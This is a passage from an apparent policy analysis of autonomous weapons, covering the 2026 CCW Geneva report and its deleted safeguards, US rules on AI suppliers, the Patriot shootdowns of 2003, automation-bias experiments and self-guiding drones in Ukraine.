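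NSPM-11 has since weakened the supplier's position further. It requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw its model even over safety concerns.

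The rule also covers changes that "materially modify" an AI system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. This is useful for controlling weapons that learn, because a supplier that updates its models remotely, as Physical Intelligence does for its customers' robots, could otherwise change a weapon's behaviour after officials had approved it. It would be reasonable to forbid such silent updates while still letting the supplier report a dangerous fault and advise the department to stop using the model.

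In June, The Next Web described the feud as ongoing. Anthropic had challenged the supply-chain designation in court, and it is unclear whether the designation still applies in December 2026.

Both Anthropic's exclusion and the directive concern weapons that act without a person, but a model like Claude is more likely to help draw up a list of targets for an officer to approve. The directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon. The House committee's defence bill would extend it to mission planning, a "big change" according to one analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Without such a change, an officer could approve 100 names from a machine's list in an hour, and none of the strikes would need a review under the directive's rules on autonomy.

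## The Geneva talks and the 2026 text on autonomous weapons

The American directive binds only American forces, and the government can rewrite it at any time. For more than ten years, diplomats in Geneva have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on a set of elements for an international instrument. On 21 November the member states gave the group two more years to write the instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

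### A convention in which every member has a veto

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its specific rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably become a sixth protocol.

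The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons can therefore veto rules on those weapons, which is a large part of why they participate. The alternative is a treaty outside the convention, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

In 2013 the members called their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over. In 2023 the members told it to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate reproduced in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft rules without first settling whether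 they would be legally binding.

The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft called the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on.

### The draft and the report

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December 2025, is one of the later drafts. The delegations had provisionally agreed on its wording, but nothing was final until they agreed on the whole text. In the last week of talks, several of them asked for deletions. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Speech-recognition software produced the UN's transcripts of these talks, so individual words may be wrong.

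The final report appeared on 14 September. In the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, the journalist Oh Se-jin compared it with the June 2026 draft and found that many of the safeguards were gone (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026).

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Weapons and technology "operating together" that are capable of doing this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
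| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition deleted |
| Scale of use | States should limit area, duration, types of target and number of engagements | Number of engagements deleted; the rest probably kept in some form |
| Deactivation | The weapon should allow timely deactivation or contain a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Probably kept in some form |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
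| Changes to mission parameters | The weapon should not be able to make significant ones without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
| Modified weapons | States should review modifications that significantly affect targeting | Deleted |

The two "probably" entries are based on Oh's list of deletions, which includes the cap on engagements but not the other limits on scale or the provision on deactivation.

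In den Bosch called the result "monumental". An article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, argues that the report "does little more than reiterate" existing law. The deleted clauses mostly support the article's view, but the definition is progress, since the group had spent years without one.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report classifies a weapon by what it is capable of doing. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch, the group's chair, said shortly before the adoption that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't take a weapon out of the category by describing it as an aid for pilots. The chair explained that "capable of" also governs the phrase about loss of life, so a weapon isn't exempt just because it is aimed at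 radars or trucks. A munition that can kill the people in a truck is covered even when its users send it against an empty one.

A second question is how much a person may leave to the machine before the definition applies. In den Bosch distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as one formation that the attackers have identified themselves, from a class of targets from which the weapon selects. The weapon counts as autonomous only in the second case. This distinction is almost the same as the one in the American directive, and just as hard to apply once a formation has scattered.

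In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari objects to the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required functional integration, which excluded equipment that a weapon can fire without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one drone may photograph a truck, a program on a distant server may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. Sari points out that this combination changes from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which parts belong to the weapon. A state might have to conduct a legal review of an ordinary analysis program because its output could be used in an attack.

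The chair had told the delegations on 31 August that the new words mean the same as the old ones. If Sari is right that they don't, the wider definition still has one advantage, because under a narrow one a state could split an autonomous weapon into a camera, a server and a missile, and claim that no single part both chooses and attacks a target.

### The deleted ban on unpredictable effects

The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances. This was arguably the most important sentence in the text for weapons that learn, because a learned recogniser can fail abruptly in conditions its makers never tested.

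Israel objected to the clause in September, arguing that the law only requires commanders to make a reasonable estimate of the harm from the information they have, and that the unexpected happens constantly in war. The United States called the clause redundant because another already required lawful use. Austria couldn't understand either objection. Its delegation answered, according to Oh, that the clause had long been in the draft without complaint and only restated existing law.

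Israel's point about the unexpected is correct, but the clause already allowed for it by requiring no more foresight than the law does. Deleting the clause doesn't make unpredictable weapons lawful, because Additional Protocol I bans attacks with weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the protocol requires. But the deletion removes an agreed statement that this ban applies to autonomous weapons, and the debate showed that such a statement was needed. If Israel and Austria read the existing rule differently, a commander who looks to existing law for guidance will find more than one answer.

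The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" also disappeared. Russia, India and Israel had found some of these terms unclear. A speaker from the University of Nottingham offered definitions from robotics. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was asking only for a weapon whose behaviour people can predict, not for absolute predictability. An engineer would express that difference as an error rate under stated conditions, but none of the proposals contained a number.

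### How far, how long and how often

Delegations disagreed about whether to require limits on area and duration, although these are the easiest limits to program. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, records China calling the references to scale, duration and area "quite limiting". China would have kept only the reference to types of target. Israel wanted the measures listed as examples for states to use "where appropriate". Earlier in the meeting, the ICRC had argued that the measures were already a bare minimum because they set no maximum area or time, and that armies apply such limits to their existing weapons.

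The cap on the number of engagements shows what is at stake. Norway wanted it because a weapon that has to stop after a few attacks gives a person the chance to check that it is still doing what the commander intended. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1 - 0.95^{3} \approx 14\% \qquad \text{after 3 attacks, and} \qquad 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\% \qquad \text{after 20.}$$

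The cap can limit repeated mistakes, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. A recogniser's mistakes are seldom independent, so a weapon that misidentifies one model of farm lorry as a rocket launcher will probably do so every time. With a cap of three, someone can notice the error after three lorries instead of twenty, if they check the results before renewing the permission. Nigeria and the ICRC supported Norway. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and other delegations considered the cap unnecessary because a limit on the "scale of operation" already includes it.

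The December draft recommended restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would have excluded soldiers. The ICRC asked the group to return to an earlier, narrower wording, objects that are military by nature, which would also exclude trucks in temporary military use. The ICRC's request in the last week shows that the chair's proposal no longer contained such a restriction.

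Deactivation was less controversial. China wanted developers to build it in "as needed", partly because some small drones shut down when they lose their connection. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point beyond which nobody can call it back, and that an autonomous one could at least break off an attack by itself. It can do so when its own sensors detect the problem, but not when headquarters learns of a ceasefire and has no working radio link to the drone.

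### Three words in a different order

The longest argument in the final week was about whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Pakistan said that in the second version "human" no longer applies to "control", so a government could claim that a weapon controls itself. Israel preferred the second version because the first might suggest that a person must supervise the weapon all the time. The United Kingdom also supported the second version, because armed forces control their weapons partly through technical means.

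Participants disagreed about human control after launch, though nobody in the quoted exchanges demanded constant supervision. The ICRC told the meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only control over its effects in a particular attack. One proposal from the chair required people to determine, from the effects they anticipated, that the use would be lawful. Ireland, supported by Norway and Pakistan, wanted people also to remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon is operating.

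Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack vehicles at a fuel depot for the next hour. Twenty minutes later, several hundred refugees stop there to rest. The commander's careful assessment before launch might satisfy the chair's wording, but Ireland's wording requires that someone still be able to recall the drone or narrow its task. Norway argued that existing law supports Ireland's approach, because the duty of constant care requires a new assessment when circumstances change.

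Singapore objected that this can't work for air defence, where an incoming missile leaves a person only seconds. Norway answered that a person must be able to apply judgement only when the law requires it. For a ship that shoots down missiles over open sea, that can be when the captain switches the system on. This reading is sensible and suggests that the two sides were closer on air defence than on the drone at the depot.

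The report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and that "must", wherever it appears in the text, refers only to obligations a state already has.

### A drone that learns during its flight

The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including changes "through real-time machine learning". This was the draft's most direct clause on learning during use, but it was a recommendation, since the sentence introducing it began with "States should".

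By June the clause covered "target or mission parameters" and allowed changes that a person had carried out or authorised. In the last week Israel wanted to replace the requirement for human authorisation with a ban on changing these parameters "in a way that would violate" the law of war. It argued that software may lawfully update itself within limits people have set beforehand. China feared the clause would amount to constant human control.

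It is unclear how much of this clause remains in paragraph 36 of the final report. Oh writes that the clause is gone. But hours before the adoption, Türkiye declared that paragraph 36D "does not preclude autonomous functions" within mission parameters that a person has authorised, such as navigation and self-protection. This reservation is hard to explain unless the draft still contained some version of the clause. Delegates met again that evening to finish the text, so they may have deleted the clause then, or rewritten it so thoroughly that Oh counted it as deleted. Oh's account deserves more weight because it concerns the published report, but it doesn't rule out that a weaker version survived.

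An example helps to show how much protection the clause would have given. A drone searches a square of countryside for enemy tanks. Before launch, a person enters the borders of the square, a time limit of two hours, and "tank" as the target class. During the flight, the software retrains the drone's recogniser by self-training, which means that it treats the vehicles it is most confident about as correct examples. The enemy has started to cover its tanks with tarpaulins, and this learning helps the drone to find them. But many farm lorries have tarpaulins too, and if the drone confidently mistakes one for a tank, the software uses that mistake as a correct example in its training.

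The area contains 20 tanks and 380 lorries. The recogniser changes as follows:

| | Tanks flagged | Lorries flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| After an hour of learning | 20 | 34 | 63% |

It is doubtful whether the drone has modified a mission parameter. The square, the time limit and the word "tank" are the same as at launch. Oh explains mission parameters as the target conditions and area of operation that people enter beforehand, and on that reading the clause permits everything the drone has done. On a broader reading, the effective target class is whatever the recogniser responds to, which now includes lorries with tarpaulins. The mention of machine learning supports the broader reading, since learning mainly changes the recogniser. But that mention could also apply to a drone that learns to extend its own search area, so the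 narrower reading remains possible.

The change also has to be significant, but the draft did not specify how to measure significance. The manufacturer could point out that the recogniser gives a different answer for only 31 of the 400 vehicles, less than 8%, and that it now identifies the one tank it used to miss. A lawyer would point out, just as accurately, that most of the vehicles it would now attack are civilian.

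Human intervention is also hard to define. If permission before take-off is enough, any drone complies as long as somebody switched on its learning function. If a person must approve each update, the operator will have to decide while the drone is flying whether to accept several million changed numbers, with no way to test them and perhaps no radio link, so the approval will protect nobody. Israel's version would not have solved the problem, because nobody can know whether an update will lead to unlawful attacks until someone has tested it.

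So the clause would probably not have stopped this drone. A plain ban on changing the target recogniser in flight, which the American directive also lacks, would have. It would also meet Türkiye's concern about navigation, since the drone could still learn how the wind affects its flight. The army could no longer adapt the recogniser during a flight, which matters if the enemy's camouflage changes by the hour. But few recognisers could learn that quickly without making the kind of mistake in the example.

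The deleted clause on modified weapons recommended a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Paragraph 37 of the report still refers to legal reviews, but without that clause the report gives less guidance on how to handle a recogniser that changes every week.

### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty thought the weakened text was still good enough to start from. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not reflect all the progress the Geneva group had made, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Of these, 66 were members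 of the CCW, just over half of its membership. A year earlier, only 42 countries had joined a statement to that effect.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol within the year. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which Løvold takes as a sign of broad support for international controls.

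The CCW's Review Conference began on 16 November and ended a day late, on Saturday 21 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the conference ended without agreement on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, it will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

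The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC had urged delegates during the conference to act at once (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026), and it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The Swiss have a point, because delegations will now at least write rules instead of elements of rules. But opponents of a treaty can bargain over every clause for two years and still insist at the end that the result be voluntary. Supporters would then have to decide whether to accept that or leave the CCW.

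Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. Jurist names the United States and Russia but not Israel, although Israel had told the expert group in September that existing law was sufficient. Russia supported further talks that month, when it welcomed the group's report and asked for a new mandate, provided that the group remained a forum for discussions. The members decide by consensus, without a recorded vote, so a state can stay silent while others make an objection it shares. More states may therefore have opposed a stronger mandate than spoke against it.

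The campaign's headline during the conference was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

### Existing law, voluntary norms or a ban

Russia holds that the law of war already applies in full to these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It adds that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to control its own. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Their case has some force, since distinction and proportionality apply to a missile however it is guided, and a badly written treaty could ban a precise weapon while leaving a cruder one legal. Austria replies that without common rules every country will develop its own interpretation. The week in September supported Austria's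 argument, because delegations that all accepted existing law could not agree on whether it requires people to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Governments can adopt these quickly and revise them when the technology changes, whereas a treaty could be out of date before enough states have ratified it. Voluntary norms can also be more detailed, because a badly chosen word doesn't create a legal risk. But a government can drop them as soon as they become inconvenient, which in a war could be within days. Governments can also withdraw from a treaty, but doing so usually requires notice and attracts attention.

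The ICRC and many of the states that want a treaty prefer to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, as the December draft did. This approach is easier to accept than a general ban because it lets states keep naval missile defences and radar-hunting drones. Its effect depends almost entirely on which weapons are banned, and terms such as "context-appropriate" leave much of that decision to each government.

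Some want to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, urged states to return to the idea. The title gives the moral reason, which would hold even if the machines made no mistakes. The practical reason is that a soldier, unlike a tank, can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, and no sensor reliably recognises either. Oh gives the example of a recogniser that has learned to look for people carrying something long and thin, which might lead the weapon to attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch.

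A ban of this kind would not protect soldiers inside a tank or the driver of a civilian truck that a weapon mistakes for a military one. Armies would also have to give up automatic guns that defend a base against attackers on foot. These are good reasons to add other rules to the ban, but weak reasons to reject it. The ban at least covers the targets that machines are worst at judging, and a soldier can understand it without a lawyer.

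### Can anyone check?

A common objection to any binding rule is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos in a satellite picture, but two drones may have the same wings, camera and processor and differ only in whether the software waits for an operator to press "confirm". Even if a state let inspectors read the code, it could install another version after they left.

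The new definition makes this harder because it covers weapons that are "capable" of attacking without a person. A great many drones may fall under the treaty if "capable" includes installed functions that the owner has not switched on. If only the current setting counts, a drone can enter or leave the treaty's scope each time its owner changes that setting.

One reply is that investigators can examine how an army uses its weapons, as they do with other suspected violations of the law of war. They rarely get a clear answer from one attack, as the UN panel found with the Kargu-2 in Libya, but they may get one from many. Suppose they listen for radio signals during 500 drone strikes. Autonomous drones are silent in 95% of strikes. Drones with a remote pilot are silent in 10%, because some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable. If 27% of all strikes were silent, the share $a$ of autonomous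 strikes follows from

$$0.95\,a + 0.10\,(1-a) = 0.27 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{0.17}{0.85} = 20\%$$

About 100 of the 500 strikes were therefore autonomous. Of the 135 silent strikes, roughly 95 were autonomous and 40 used a cable. The investigators could show that the army was using autonomous weapons, but could not prove that any particular strike was autonomous. They also need to know how common cables are, because if pilots used them in 27% of strikes, the same recordings would fit an army with no autonomous drones.

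Under most of the proposals, autonomy is legal within limits. Investigators would need the weapon's records to find out which area, duration and target class the crew had set, which is why the loss of the word "traceable" matters. A treaty could require each weapon to keep a log and each army to deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with a neutral body after every mission. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but it would no longer match if anybody changed the log later. It would not prove that the log was true to begin with, or that the army had logged every mission.

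Some limits are easier to check after an attack than others. The place where a munition came down shows whether it stayed in its permitted area, if investigators know what that area was. Unexploded munitions in a field show that a self-destruct mechanism failed. A ban on learning in flight is among the hardest limits to check, because investigators would have to compare the recogniser at launch with the recogniser at impact, which usually burns with the drone.

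The other reply is that states often respect a norm without inspection. In 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspectors, and armies own many lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, some of which can damage eyes. Yet no army is known to have used purpose-built blinding lasers on a large scale since. Military lawyers, procurement officers and manufacturers apply such rules in their daily work, so a ban can change what an army buys even without inspections.

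The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent, but it depends on what a weapon was designed for, a test that the expert group rejected for autonomous weapons. Armies also lost almost nothing by giving up blinding lasers, which offered little that other weapons didn't. Autonomy, by contrast, is most valuable when the enemy jams the radio link and remotely piloted drones become useless. An army in that position gains a great deal by changing the setting, and it can expect its opponent to have considered doing the same.

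Still, much of the law of war has never had inspectors. Nobody verifies in advance that an artillery battery will respect proportionality, yet few people think the rule is worthless. The lack of verification is a better argument against a treaty that would endanger its members if a rival cheated. A state gives up relatively little by keeping its drones away from people on foot, or by stopping their recognition software from learning during a flight, even if its enemy does neither. But a state that gave up autonomy altogether could lose battles because of it, so it would want more assurance than anyone in Geneva can offer.

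## Human supervision in combat: Patriot in 2003 and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Ethics software and law both rely on human supervisors. Arkin's governor needs people to rate its targets, the American directive exempts some weapons from a senior review if an operator supervises them, and the Geneva report calls for "control and human judgment". Two wars have tested how well such supervision works. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, with people at the controls both times. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, so engineers have built drones that can finish an attack on their own.

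### A Tornado that looked like a missile

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s.

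Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

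Other checks failed too. Military aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's device did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

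The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They sent the radio query, got no answer and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But their trainers had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the faulty device on the jet. It did not find that the crew had broken a rule. According to FlightGlobal, a separate report by US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" and within their rules of engagement. They did their job as the Army had defined it. Their only independent evidence was an unanswered radio query, and neither a missile nor a friendly jet with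 a broken device would have answered.

### Launchers to ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting only to prepare, but in automatic mode a battery with a ready launcher fires by itself. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

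Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Because they agreed, they became "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. It is unclear which version is right. Hawley studied the inquiry's documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but Central Command's summary is the official finding.

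Both accounts give reason to doubt human supervision. In Hawley's account, the supervisor did not know, or had forgotten, what the order would do. In Central Command's, three groups checked the track and became more confident in a mistake, perhaps because they all relied on similar radars and software.

The accounts also differ on who was to blame. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

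### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Patriot crews shot down two of them, or about one in every 20,500 flights, which sounds like a very low error rate.

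But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American batteries fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Real targets were so rare that a few false alarms made up a large share of the total, as with the vehicles in the town that Arkin's governor might patrol. The record was even worse for anti-radiation missiles, because the only target that American crews engaged as one was the Tornado.

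Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. A crew that knew it would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on its screen. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army's inquiry concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. But better training would not have solved everything. The general who asked him to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the one moment it is wrong.

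The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown, when it forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, and Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because no more Iraqi missiles came.

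People also make such mistakes without a computer's help. The Board counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the attackers mistook it for an enemy battery.

### Do officers trust the machine too much?

Hawley partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for this bias. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

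Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and had to decide from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong. They could keep their first answer or change it.

In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for the public. These totals include trials in which the advice was correct and this mistake was therefore impossible. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates in trials with wrong advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

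Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and find far more of it. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got advice from an algorithm in 44% of them, or about 519 trials, almost exactly the number in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, so cadets who kept a correct answer would count as rejecting good advice.

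The result on automation bias is more solid, but the participants had an advantage over the Patriot crews. They studied the picture and committed to an answer before they heard the advice, while a Patriot crew had no picture and saw the computer's answer first. The test also took about 12 minutes, too short for boredom to matter.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. What instructors say about a machine's reliability thus affects how often people defer to it. This fits the events of 2003, since Patriot's instructors had told crews to trust the system.

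*Black Box Warfare* (2026) also found little sign of blind trust. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting program, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. The participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), who helped to run the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed the difference.

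Shereshevsky is more worried about speed. He gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year and a program that finds 50 a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of the program's targets would need more than eight hours a day. Even if every target is lawful, he argues, armies will destroy far more than they used to, because a shortage of targets no longer limits them.

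Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of human supervision "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. The two experiments count against this as a general rule, but it fairly describes the Patriot crews, who had a minute to decide and almost no information except the computer's label.

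### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Unlike the Patriot crews, drone pilots in Ukraine can usually see the target on video, but jamming can cut off the video. Drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (cited in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Both armies therefore try hard to jam the radio signals that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's pictures.

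A drone with self-guidance attacks roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies it towards the target by remote control. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, software can work out the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures, as the Ukrainian defence ministry describes in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).
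2. The pilot picks a target on the screen and marks it. This is the lock-on.
3. Software on the drone finds the marked object again in each new camera image and steers towards it. It needs no radio link, so jamming no longer matters. Smoke or a similar vehicle driving past can still make it lose the target or follow the wrong one.
4. Some drones also carry a recogniser for classes of object such as tanks. It can suggest targets for the pilot to mark. If it chooses one without asking, the machine has selected the target.

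A drone that does only the first three steps is semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person selected the target. Adding the fourth step may require only a software update, since the camera and the computer are already on board.

Lock-on also means that the pilot's decision can be out of date by the time the drone arrives. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the range of target recognition at about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 kilometre in 36. In 36 seconds, somebody may have walked up to the tank that the pilot chose as a target, and the pilot can't call off the attack if the link is gone.

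### Numbers, and who supplies them

According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukrainian units began to use self-guidance on a large scale in 2025, on small quadcopters, and added it to longer-range winged drones in 2026. One of these, the Hornet, can fly more than 200 kilometres. An unnamed defence source told Janes that Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets against targets in Russia in about three months, and that most of the strikes relied on "AI guidance and targeting" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

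That phrase doesn't specify who chose the targets. A Hornet might steer itself to a fuel depot that an officer picked the day before, or it might search a road for trucks. Janes's reference guide says that the drone can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but not how Ukraine uses it. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones follow pre-programmed routes to their targets, while people still control some of those sent against especially valuable targets. Both sources are anonymous, and the Russian one works for a government at war.

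The best available figure on hit rates comes from CSIS, which found that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The gain presumably varies with the amount of jamming and the pilot's skill, so the figure probably does not hold for every drone.

Other evidence is thinner. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without AI guidance (The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). This is one success, and nobody reports how many attempts failed. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, writes that drones built to shoot down other drones succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance, but this is a maximum rather than an average.

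A second figure of 95% refers to the share of an attack that was automated, not to a success rate. Fedorov announced that an interceptor had automated 95% of an attack on a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, and that the operator had clicked once (Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*). The click could still be a real decision if the operator had time to look at the target first, and over open country a flying Shahed is hard to confuse with anything civilian.

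Ukraine's government records every drone strike, and its president says drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025. Units earn points for results and can exchange them for drones and other equipment. The recordings should make it harder to invent hits, but the points give units a reason to claim hits when the footage is unclear.

### Training on last month's battles

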